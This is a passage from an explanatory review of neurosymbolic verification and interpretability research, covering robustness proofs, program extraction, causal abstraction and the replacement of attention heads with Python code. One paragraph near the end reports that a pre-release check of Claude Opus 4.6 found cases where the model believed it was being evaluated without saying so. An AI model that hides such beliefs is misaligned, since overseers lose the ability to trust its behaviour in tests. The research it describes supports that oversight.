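Calculating the lowest possible p exactly can require checking every combination of the concepts' highest and lowest probabilities, and the number of combinations doubles with each concept. The method instead calculates a range of possible values at each step, from the pixels through both networks to the rule. Suppose the allowed changes keep the probability of braking between 0.6 and 0.9, accelerating between 0.1 and 0.4, a red light between 0.3 and 0.4, and a car between 0.1 and 0.2. Using the worst value of each term separately gives a lower bound of 0.6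 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648. The true minimum is 0.792, because the probability of accelerating must be 0.4 when the probability of braking is 0.6. Since the calculated bound is never above the true minimum, the method cannot prove a false property, though it can fail to prove a true one.

This approximation makes the method fast. On sums of five handwritten digits, it verified 76.7% of cases at ε = 0.001, compared with 78.3% for a version that handled the addition exactly. At ε = 0.01, the exact version did not finish any of these sums in 72 hours. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit reader alone.

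Manginas and colleagues then tested the driving rule on dashcam images of 240 × 320 pixels. Each check took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change to a pixel value (ε) | Images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can record. A result of 0% may occur because the calculated ranges are too wide, so it does not show that every image can be made to break the rule. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks with verification in mind would allow proofs for much larger changes.

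The rule also depends on the detector's own concepts. If the detector gives red lights and cars a probability of zero, p equals p(brake) + p(accelerate), which is always 1. A detector that always did this would therefore pass for every image, like the traffic-sign detector that never reported a sign. The detector in this experiment was 97.2% accurate on test images, so it did not have this fault, but the verification result alone could not have ruled it out.

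### Do neurosymbolic models resist attack better?

Proofs are still limited to small networks or tiny changes, so developers also test robustness by attacking a model, using full knowledge of it to find small changes to an input that make its answer wrong. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, February 2025) compared neurosymbolic models trained with Scallop against purely neural ones whose image or sound networks had a similar design. The table gives each model's accuracy before the attack and the share of that accuracy it lost. All the Scallop models used only the three most likely combinations of concepts for each answer.

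| Task | Neural: accuracy | Neural: lost | Scallop: accuracy | Scallop: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | 97.5% | 18.1% | 97.8% | 6.6% |
| Adding five digits | 28.3% | 99.1% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| Counting 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 31.4% | 98.1% | 9.0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 97.2% | 71.3% | 94.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 60.0% | 81.8% | 70.5% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 66.4% | 84.8% | 86.9% |
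| Connected dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 71.3% | 73.4% | 99.0% |

The neurosymbolic models were clearly more robust at arithmetic and counting. The row for adding five digits is a poor comparison because the neural model never learned that task properly. On the counting task, both models were about equally accurate before the attack, but the neural model lost over three times as much accuracy under it. A likely reason is that an attacker can make either model misread a digit, but only the neural model has learned its own method of counting, which the attacker can also exploit.

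The advantage did not carry over to the other tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the attack left both models with less than 5% accuracy. On leaves and spoken words, the neurosymbolic models lost more accuracy. Richards and colleagues used weaker attacks for these two tasks, so rows for different tasks are not directly comparable.

In the Pathfinder task, a model must decide whether a line connects two dots. The Scallop model is meant to identify the dots and the connections between neighbouring points, then use a program to look for a path. When Richards and colleagues plotted its concepts, they found the same pattern of connections in every image, regardless of the actual lines. The model used a reasoning shortcut, giving its answer by switching a single dot on or off. The attack removed almost all of the model's accuracy.

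Richards and colleagues link the shortcut to the model's vulnerability, which is plausible because an attacker would have to change only one concept. However, a single task is not enough to establish a general connection, and they did not examine whether shortcuts explain the results for leaves and speech. The readable concepts did reveal a fault that accuracy alone would not have revealed, since the two models were about equally accurate before the attack.

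### Keeping the proof with the program

A verified network is usually part of a larger system, and a proof about the network may not hold for the whole system. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) proposes writing the program and its proof together so that they cannot become inconsistent. Her example is a car following another car that travels at constant speed. If the following car is closing in at speed v and brakes at a constant rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to match the other car's speed. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 metres.

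The proof that the cars never collide has three parts. A network solver such as Marabou proves that whenever the gap is larger than v²/2B, the network brakes at a rate of at least B. Another proof converts this result into real distances and speeds, because the network's numbers are scaled to between −1 and 1. Finally, a theorem prover uses the equations of motion to show that a car that brakes this hard never closes the gap. The example is deliberately simple, since this car always brakes, but a proof for a more useful controller would need the same three parts.

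A language called Vehicle lets developers state the network's property once and translates it for the different tools. It can also turn the property into a training objective, so that the network learns to satisfy it. When Komendantskaya described it in 2025, Vehicle worked with only one network solver, Marabou, and one theorem prover, Agda. Other provers are better suited than Agda to the equations of motion in the car example.

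The solvers themselves can contain bugs or make rounding errors, and programs as large as Marabou are too complex to verify directly. Researchers have instead made Marabou produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. In the example with one pixel, the certificate would combine x > 0.5 with x ≤ 0.4 to give 0.5 < 0.4, which is false. Desmartin and colleagues, whose work Komendantskaya describes, wrote such a checker and proved it correct. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the constraints, but it would also accept a vacuous proof.

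## Turning small trained networks into readable code

The trees and driving programs that researchers verified replaced the networks they came from, so nobody had to know how those networks worked. Other researchers want to recover the procedure that a trained network itself uses and write it as code. They usually begin with small networks trained on tasks such as sorting a list or adding numbers. These tasks, unlike recognising a pedestrian, have known correct algorithms, so researchers can check whether an extracted program is right.

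*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. In 2023, a compiler called Tracr turned RASP programs into transformer weights, which gave researchers networks whose algorithms they knew in advance. The same year, a method called Transformer Programs did the reverse by training transformers under strict constraints that let software convert them into code. MIPS (2024) was a method for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. It approximated the memory with a finite set of states, searched for formulas that describe how the states change, and wrote those formulas as Python.

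### A transformer built for extraction

In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to the same long list of numbers, so many features overlap and no single number has a clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues designed the Discrete Transformer to avoid this. It keeps a list of separate variables, each a single number. A component appends its result as a new variable and leaves the old ones unchanged.

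Each component also learns which variables to read. Early in training, it reads a weighted mixture of all of them. A setting called the temperature then falls from 10 to 0.1, which concentrates the weight until the component reads one variable for each of its inputs.

The design also separates moving data from calculating with it. An attention head can only copy a number from one position in the sequence to another. Very small networks do the arithmetic, usually taking two numbers from the same position and outputting one. A final layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of the variables.

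### Recovering the code

Under these restrictions, each component can do only a few things. Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They record each arithmetic unit's inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits the data. They then work backwards from the final weighted sum, dropping variables with very small weights and replacing each remaining one with its copying rule or formula, until only the original inputs are left.

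One network learned the XOR of the current bit and the previous one. With clearer variable names, and with two heads that both copy the previous bit merged into one, the recovered program is:

```
previous = the bit one place back
m = 3.57 × (previous − 0.41) × (current − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 × m + 0.17 × current + 0.17 × previous
```

Nobody would write XOR this way, but multiplying out the brackets gives almost exactly

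output = current + previous − 2 × current × previous.

This gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for a 1 and a 0, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two 1s. A person can follow every line of the raw program, but its meaning becomes clear only after the algebra, which Zhang and colleagues also automate.

### How accurate the programs were

Zhang and colleagues tried 29 tasks, 24 of which have whole-number answers. The extracted programs were 100% accurate on test data for 20 of the 24. The exceptions were binary addition (99%), checking whether brackets balance (98%), dividing a binary number by three (67%) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (2%). MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24 tasks, but it could not handle the five tasks that involve continuous quantities, such as calculating the height of a falling object.

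The worst failures seem to come from training rather than extraction. A faithful program has to reproduce the network's mistakes, and in these cases the program's typical error matched the network's. Both were about 10.6 on the magnetic task and about 0.47 on division by three.

The choice of tasks helped the results, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes. The network's design also has to suit the task. A small network failed to learn the XOR of three bits when each arithmetic unit could take only two inputs, but it succeeded when each unit could take three.

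The program for running totals shows why perfect test accuracy can mislead. It adds the latest total to the number nine places back, which is the next number to add only because every list in the data had ten numbers, followed by the totals. With a list of any other length, the program would add the wrong number. Anyone who reads the code can see this, but testing it on more lists of ten would never reveal it.

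Larger networks gave longer programs because several components learned the same operation. A four-layer network trained to add two neighbouring numbers gave a 78-line program, which a penalty on unnecessary weights in the final layer cut to 22 lines. More seriously, the method works only on networks trained in this restricted form, so it cannot convert an existing language model. For those models, researchers have to approximate components such as attention heads with separate programs.

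### Proving that a learned circuit is right

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (November 2026), Hara and Watanabe proved that their learned programs were correct instead of relying on test accuracy alone. Their networks learn relations in families and graphs, such as whether one person is another's grandparent or whether a path of at most six steps links two points. During training, on–off gates select which units and connections to keep. Once they have proved a network correct, they freeze it, and later networks can use its output as an input. For example, the network for six-step paths builds on earlier ones for two and four steps.

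To prove that a network is correct, software first calculates the range of outputs the network can produce in every possible case and turns the result into a logical rule. One network for "has a father" outputs about −8.4 for anyone with no father in the data and about 15.4 for anyone with one. Since a positive output means yes, the rule is "someone is this person's father". The software then tries to prove that the rule is equivalent to the correct definition. A successful proof covers families or graphs of any finite size. The rules can be very long at first. One for whether a point has a red neighbour ran to 355,428 characters before simplification reduced it to a short statement.

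Of 140 attempts at 14 tasks, 96 ended in a proof, with at least one success for every task. The extracted rules also revealed errors that testing had missed. Two networks that counted a point's outgoing connections made no mistakes on the test data, but their rules also required at least one point in the graph that was not red. Tests on graphs containing only red points confirmed the fault.

This method needs the correct definition in advance. In a separate experiment on two simpler tasks, Hara and Watanabe tried a checker that tested for only some general properties of the right answer. When its feedback also guided training, it accepted all 20 networks, but 12 had learned the wrong rule. Outside toy tasks, developers can often state only such partial requirements. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers.

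### Asking a language model to read the weights

Both methods require specially designed networks. A language model that could read raw weights might explain ordinary networks too. An earlier report by Takehi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this in some cases, for instance by naming the game that a small network had learned to play. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude received the weights as text, with no tools, and had to work out what kind of images each network classified, which is easier than working out the whole algorithm.

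Claude correctly named CIFAR-10 and found a real pattern in the last layer that separated the animals from the vehicles. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude found the pattern in its new position but still named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that classified animal photographs, and called the output for trees "frog". Its calculations were often right, but it seems to have taken the class names from a familiar dataset.

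Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. He also did not ask Claude to calculate a network's output, which would have tested directly whether it could follow the computation. Specialised models may do better. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, language models trained to read weights with the help of code, which simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. Predicting a network's output is easier than explaining how the network computes it, though.

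### Testing whether the network takes the same steps

A correct program may still use different steps from the network, as in the earlier example of a network that memorised a table of digit sums. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, it computed previous + max(0, current − previous). When they removed its arithmetic units, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead. Here too, both programs always give the same answer.

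Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network's internal computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the network N and the algorithm A as causal models. Each consists of variables and rules for calculating them from one another. An intervention i overrides some of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value. A is an abstraction of N if there is a translation τ of network states into algorithm states, and a translation ω of network interventions into algorithm interventions, such that

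τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

for every intervention considered. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons.

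Researchers test such a claim with interchange interventions, the swaps of internal values described for the digit adder. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that it first stores a + b in a particular neuron. The network answers 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and 20 for 4, 7 and 9. The researcher repeats the first run but gives the neuron its value from the second. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 14, because the neuron holds 4 + 7 from the second run and c is still 3.

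| Neuron's contribution | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | (4 + 7) + 3 = 14 |
| b + c | 1 + (7 + 9) = 17 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

An answer of 14 supports the claim. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of answers that match the algorithm's prediction.

The result also depends on which neurons the researcher swaps. If one neuron stores a, another stores b, and the network adds all three numbers only at the end, swapping both neurons together still gives 14. The network would pass the test without computing a + b as a single number. The researcher can also compare inputs with the same sum. If the network has already added a and b, the neurons should have the same values for 4 and 7 as for 5 and 6.

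A variable may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds a + b + 2c and another holds a + b − 2c, and the output is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. The average of the two neurons is a + b, although neither holds that sum by itself. Swapping the first neuron alone gives 21, while swapping the average and leaving the difference unchanged gives 14. Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It trains an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's values in new coordinates, so that swapping some of those coordinates has the same effect as swapping the variable in the algorithm. The original version allowed only rotations, which are enough to separate the average from the difference here.

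### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof requires a few further conditions, mainly that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

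In the adder, for example, if a layer's values still identify a, b and c, a complicated enough map can decode them and calculate b + c or any other intermediate step in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can produce layer values that make the network give the predicted answer. The map then computes the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to give different inputs different values at that layer.

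Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then picks the right one. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched small language models with up to 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even when the models' weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the perfect score was not evidence of how they might solve it.

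One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, because the map requires perfect information about the network and may not work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. They note that philosophers faced a similar problem when loose definitions of computation seemed to make it trivial for a physical system to implement an algorithm. For the adder, a researcher could fit the map on numbers below 10 and test it on larger ones. An ordinary test set is probably too easy, because the maps for the random language models also scored well on held-out examples.

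Another reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The general theorem then no longer applies, and in the sentence task such maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. The dilemma in the title is that some networks appear to store information in ways that simple maps cannot find, but there is no agreed point at which a more flexible map begins to perform the computation itself instead of finding it in the network.

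Even simple maps can be misleading. In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the absurd hypothesis that a language model makes a verb plural when its subject is a woman. They found a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, that made the hypothesis appear to hold under interchange interventions. The map linked a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The model does not normally connect the two, so the map had created the apparent feature.

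The same problem affected a plausible hypothesis about addition. To calculate 27 + 64, a person carries a 1 because 7 + 4 exceeds 9. Replacing this carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find a carry with this effect in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, but they could using the slightly more flexible map. However, when they removed the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Almost half of all pairs of digits need a carry, so a model that depended on those dimensions should have done much worse. The removal test is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

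Researchers disagree about how far such cases undermine the method. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that some swaps succeed only by using directions that later layers normally ignore, and so misrepresent the model. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such directions. *Parasite Features* accepts that swaps can use these directions, but objects to combining directions that the model processes independently. A convincing match therefore needs more than high accuracy under interventions. The same map should also fail on an untrained network and work on inputs unlike those used to fit it, and removing the supposed variable should reduce performance on the task.

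The Discrete Transformer avoids part of this difficulty because each variable is a single number in a known place, so researchers can swap it without a learned map. Zhang and colleagues fitted each head and arithmetic unit separately, which is better evidence of faithfulness than matching final answers alone. But they measured the fidelity of the complete programs only by their outputs, so interchange interventions would be a useful additional test.

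### Rules that summarise decisions

Some extracted programs describe a network's decisions without describing its computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review by Sawant and Krejčí, discusses NeSyFOLD, which extracts rules from image classifiers. Each filter in the classifier's last layer of filters responds to some visual pattern. For every training image, NeSyFOLD marks each of these filters as on or off, depending on whether its response exceeds a threshold. A rule-learning algorithm then finds rules that predict the class from these on/off values. One rule might be that an image shows a kitchen if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off.

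To make the rules readable, NeSyFOLD finds the images that activate a filter most strongly and compares the highlighted areas with objects people have outlined. It then names the filter after the object with the greatest overlap. A resulting rule might be "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow but no sink". The name is only the best available match, so a filter called "bed" may also respond to sofas.

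The classifier may not follow this rule. Its remaining layers receive the strength of every filter's response, while the rule uses only whether a few filters are on or off. The network might combine many weak signals and never treat a sink as an exception. Sawant and Krejčí conclude that such rules often approximate the boundary between a network's decisions, whereas mechanistic interpretability aims to find the algorithm the network runs. They see the two approaches as complementary.

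A summary of decisions can be enough if the rules replace the last part of the network, because people can then inspect the rules that decide each case. It can also help an auditor find suspicious patterns, such as a hospital image classifier's dependence on a label in the corner of the scan. But if the original network stays in use, the auditor needs to know whether it relies on the filters named in the rules. An interchange intervention could test the bedroom rule by running the network on a bedroom image while setting the "sink" filter's response to the one it has for a kitchen image. If the network still classifies the image as a bedroom, the rule's exception does not describe how the network reached that decision.

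## Replacing attention heads in language models with Python programs

Restricted designs such as the Discrete Transformer can give complete programs, but developers of large language models do not use them. In June 2026, Hayes and colleagues tried a less ambitious approach that works on ordinary models. They explained only the attention heads, one at a time, and tested the explanations by replacing the heads' attention patterns with Python functions and running the model.

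An earlier step was to explain single neurons with logical formulas. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas searched for logical combinations of concepts, such as "bed or sofa, but not person", that closely matched a neuron's behaviour. These formulas are precise but limited, whereas a Python function can also count words, look for punctuation or use a grammatical parser.

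### From attention patterns to code

Each program receives only the text and must return a head's whole table of attention weights, with one row for each token. Hayes and colleagues studied all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT-base (144), GPT-2 small (144), TinyLlama (704) and Llama-3B (672). They ran the models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded each head's tables. They kept the strongest 2.5% of the weights and listed them in a prompt as pairs of words. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, used the list to write Python functions that might produce the same pattern.

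Software ran each function and compared its attention table with the head's real one, giving the worst possible score to any function that crashed. The measure at this stage was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical patterns and largest for patterns with no overlap. Claude then saw the examples where its best function had scored highest and lowest, and revised the function once. The researchers kept whichever version did better on held-out stories. The final library had one program per head and cost about $150 in model fees, or nine cents a head.

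Many of the programs are very simple. A minimal one, for a head that always looks at the first token, would be:

```
def first_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
    return A
```

The symbols in such code are easier to define than "red light" was in the driving model. "First token" has an exact meaning, and "verb" means whatever the parser labels as a verb. The summaries of the programs are less reliable. To see what kinds of heads GPT-2 contains, Hayes and colleagues had the language model sort the programs into six categories using their docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of each function. The language model also wrote these descriptions, which are not always accurate.

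### Scoring the overlap

To report how well a program fits, Hayes and colleagues divide the attention that the two tables share by the attention that appears in either:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â).

A is the head's table, Â is the program's, and each sum runs over every cell. Suppose the text is "Lily saw Tom" and the program above replaces a head that mostly attends to the first word.

| Token | Head's weights on Lily, saw, Tom | Program's weights | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
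|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| saw | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Tom | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | | | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The overlap is 2.4/3.6, or 67%. Because each row adds up to one, the overlap depends only on m, the average share of attention that the program puts in the wrong place, and equals (1 − m)/(1 + m). In the example, the program misplaces 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in the three rows, so m is 0.2.

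For each head, Hayes and colleagues searched the library for the program with the highest overlap. The table gives the mean of these best scores. The last column shows how much attention a program with exactly that score would misplace.

| Model | Heads | Mean best overlap | Attention misplaced at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 18% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% | 15% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 12% |

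The abstract instead gives the median, which is the score of the middle head when all are ranked. This can differ a good deal from the mean. If three heads score 95%, 90% and 25%, the median is 90% but the mean is 70%. The best fits reach 99%, while a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%, and the median largely fails to reflect how bad the worst fits are. BERT did worst of the four models, with low scores for most of its heads. It uses later words as well as earlier ones, so its heads have more positions to attend to.

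The ranking of the models is less clear than these means suggest. Llama-3B has the highest mean, but an appendix describes its scores as generally moderate compared with the confident matches in GPT-2, and notes that poorly fitted heads appear throughout Llama-3B.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that overlap rises with size because heads in larger models have narrower jobs. This is possible, but the comparison covers only three models, and the search also favored the larger two. If the search for each head covered only programs written for that head's model, as the description of the method implies, there were 144 candidates for each head in GPT-2 and 704 for each head in TinyLlama. Having more candidates raises the best score even if the heads are no simpler.

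A program can also score high while missing the interesting part of what a head does. If a head always puts 90% of its attention on the first token and 10% on the subject of the sentence, the first-token program misplaces 10%, so its overlap is 0.9/1.1, or 82%. That is above the average for Llama-3B, although the program ignores the subject. Hayes and colleagues observe that many heads in Llama-3B mainly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. Their programs clearly beat three baselines: uniform attention, a random token in each row, and a single random column. None of these reliably picks the first token, so beating them is not a demanding test for heads that mainly attend to it.

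### Running the model with the programs in place

Overlap counts all misplaced attention equally, so the researchers also measured how much the model's behaviour changed when they replaced its attention tables with the programs' tables. They call these replacements interchange interventions, though the new values come from a program rather than another run of the model.

They mainly measured the effect on perplexity, which describes how well a language model predicts text:

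perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads in order of overlap, starting with the highest. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. For a model with a perplexity of 10, that would be a rise to 11.6, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 10% to about 8.6%. This is a modest loss for removing the learned attention patterns of 168 heads in a model the size of Llama-3B. However, these were the heads that the programs fitted best, and the loss was measured on the same collection of stories that the researchers used to write the programs.

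Replacing heads with a simple pattern based on position did far more damage than replacing them with the fitted programs. TinyLlama's perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after the researchers had replaced only 5% of its heads (about 35) this way. They also inserted programs that matched a head to varying degrees. The lower the overlap, the more perplexity rose, and the rank correlation between the two was stronger than 0.9 in every model (1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly). The overlap score is therefore related to how much a replacement harms the model's predictions, despite its weakness with first-token heads.

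The researchers then gave the altered models six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations, and cause and effect. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly lower the scores. These questions are very different from children's stories, so the programs were not merely fitted to one kind of text. But a multiple-choice score falls only when a wrong option becomes more likely than the right one, so it can stay the same while the model's predictions get noticeably worse.

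Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model can also perform well after a replacement if the replaced head contributed little.

### Heads that the model can do without

Comparing replacement with deletion can separate these explanations. Deleting a head removes its contribution, so if replacing the head with a program harms the model's performance much less than deleting it, the program must supply something useful. If deletion does as little harm as replacement, the replacement test provides almost no evidence that the program is right.

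The rise in perplexity when a program replaces an attention head doesn't show how much of the head's contribution the program preserves unless it is compared with the rise from deleting the head. Suppose a model's perplexity is 10 and a program raises it to 10.4. If deleting the head would have raised it to 14, the program has prevented nine tenths of the damage. If deletion would have raised it only to 10.5, the program has prevented one fifth.

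Removing an attention head from a model can be harmless, even when giving the same head a wrong attention pattern might be disastrous. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something, and many heads attend mostly to the first token. Forcing such a head to attend elsewhere makes it pass on irrelevant information, which can be worse than passing on nothing. It is therefore easier for a replacement program to outperform a wrong pattern than to outperform deletion.

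Earlier researchers had found that many attention heads can be removed with little loss in performance. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the slight improvement in some question-answering scores after a few replacements is a similar effect. They chose to explain every head anyway, because a head that is unnecessary for a prediction may still reflect something learned that affects how the model handles new inputs. This is a good reason to write programs for those heads, but it does not make the replacement test stronger evidence that the programs are right.

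### Programs written for other heads

The best program for a head was usually one that Claude had written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some functions are general enough to describe many heads. It also shows that Claude often failed to find the best available description from the examples it saw, and that much of the success came from searching the library afterwards.

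Searching a large library of programs can turn up matches by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many places without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several methods for explaining neural networks also produce plausible results for networks with random weights, and argue that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

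Chance alone is unlikely to produce an overlap of 70% or 80% across many stories, but a simple program could still fit for uninteresting reasons. An untrained head often spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, and a one-line program can reproduce that pattern very well even though the head has learned nothing. Scoring the same library on untrained copies of the four models would show how much of the overlap depends on training.

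### What the programs leave out

Besides deciding where to look, a head passes on information from the tokens it has chosen. For token i, what it passes on is built from

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a list of numbers that the head computes from token j. The programs supply A, but v still comes from the network. If a program makes a head look from "her" back to "Lily", the reader learns where the information comes from but not whether the head is copying the name, the gender or something else. The layers between the attention heads, which do much of the model's calculation, also remain as they were.

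The programs may also produce the right pattern by a different method from the head. A function might use a parser to find the subject of a sentence, while the head uses a cruder cue, such as the nearest capitalised word, that usually gives the same answer in children's stories. Replacing the whole table cannot distinguish the two, because it doesn't test the steps inside the function. Stories in which the subject and the nearest capitalised word differ would be a better test. The program also takes the original text as input, whereas the head takes the output of earlier layers. If a researcher altered those layers, the head's pattern might change, but the program's would not.

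nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes an attempt to cover the missing parts of GPT-2. It uses transcoders, small networks that learn to reproduce a component's output from a limited number of features. One kind replaces the calculation of where each head looks, another replaces what the head passes on, and a third replaces the layers in between. For the attention patterns, typically only 10 to 20 features are active for each token. This reaches much more of the model than the Python programs do, but a feature is a learned direction in the model's internal numbers, and a person still has to work out what it stands for. The Python programs have the opposite strength, since their steps are readable but they cover only one part of the computation.

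The choice of text limits what either method can find. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), commenting on other recent work, notes that people wanted to reverse-engineer language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A program fitted to simple stories may describe a head well on those stories but miss what the head does with computer code or a legal contract. The question-answering tests reduce this worry a little, but they measure the whole model's answers, not whether each program still matches its head.

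### Programs compared with descriptions in words

Many researchers explain a model's components in ordinary language. A description like "looks back at the subject of the sentence" is easier to read than a function, but it doesn't specify what happens when there are two subjects or none. A function returns a specific attention table for every text, so anyone can find the cases where it is wrong. Unlike a description, it can also run inside the model. Hayes and colleagues add that programs can be formally verified, though a proof about one attention table would prove very little about the model's answers.

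Descriptions in words can also be tested. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in language models, then checked whether the descriptions could predict when the neurons would fire. They conclude that neurons are predictable and easy to describe briefly. One of their example neurons responds mostly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would predict this neuron correctly nearly all the time, much as a first-token program scores well on a head that occasionally does something else.

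Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further by turning the text back into numbers. They start with an activation, a list of numbers the model produces as it processes its input. One copy of the model learns to describe the activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct it from those words alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

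While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A sentence can state such a belief directly, but nobody knows how to write a Python function that recognises it from the text alone.

However, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The two copies could in principle come to use a phrase as a code for some pattern of numbers, regardless of its English meaning. The digit adder that got its sums right with the wrong digits had a similar problem, since both systems' training checks only the final result. Both copies start out as ordinary language models, though, so words are more likely to keep their normal meanings.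 The researchers also found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their main findings with other methods.

Programs work better than verbal descriptions when a behaviour is simple enough to specify exactly and the researcher wants to predict or replace it. Descriptions are more useful for finding out what a model is representing at a particular moment, provided that someone checks them independently.

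### Whether a complete account is possible

Hayes and colleagues hope eventually to describe every part of a language model symbolically, so that people can read, change and test it like any other software. Even very small networks can be hard to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters and did not fully understand it. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has about 98,000 weights that determine which tokens it attends to. A short Python function can approximate the effect of these weights, but it does not provide a full understanding in Hilton's sense.

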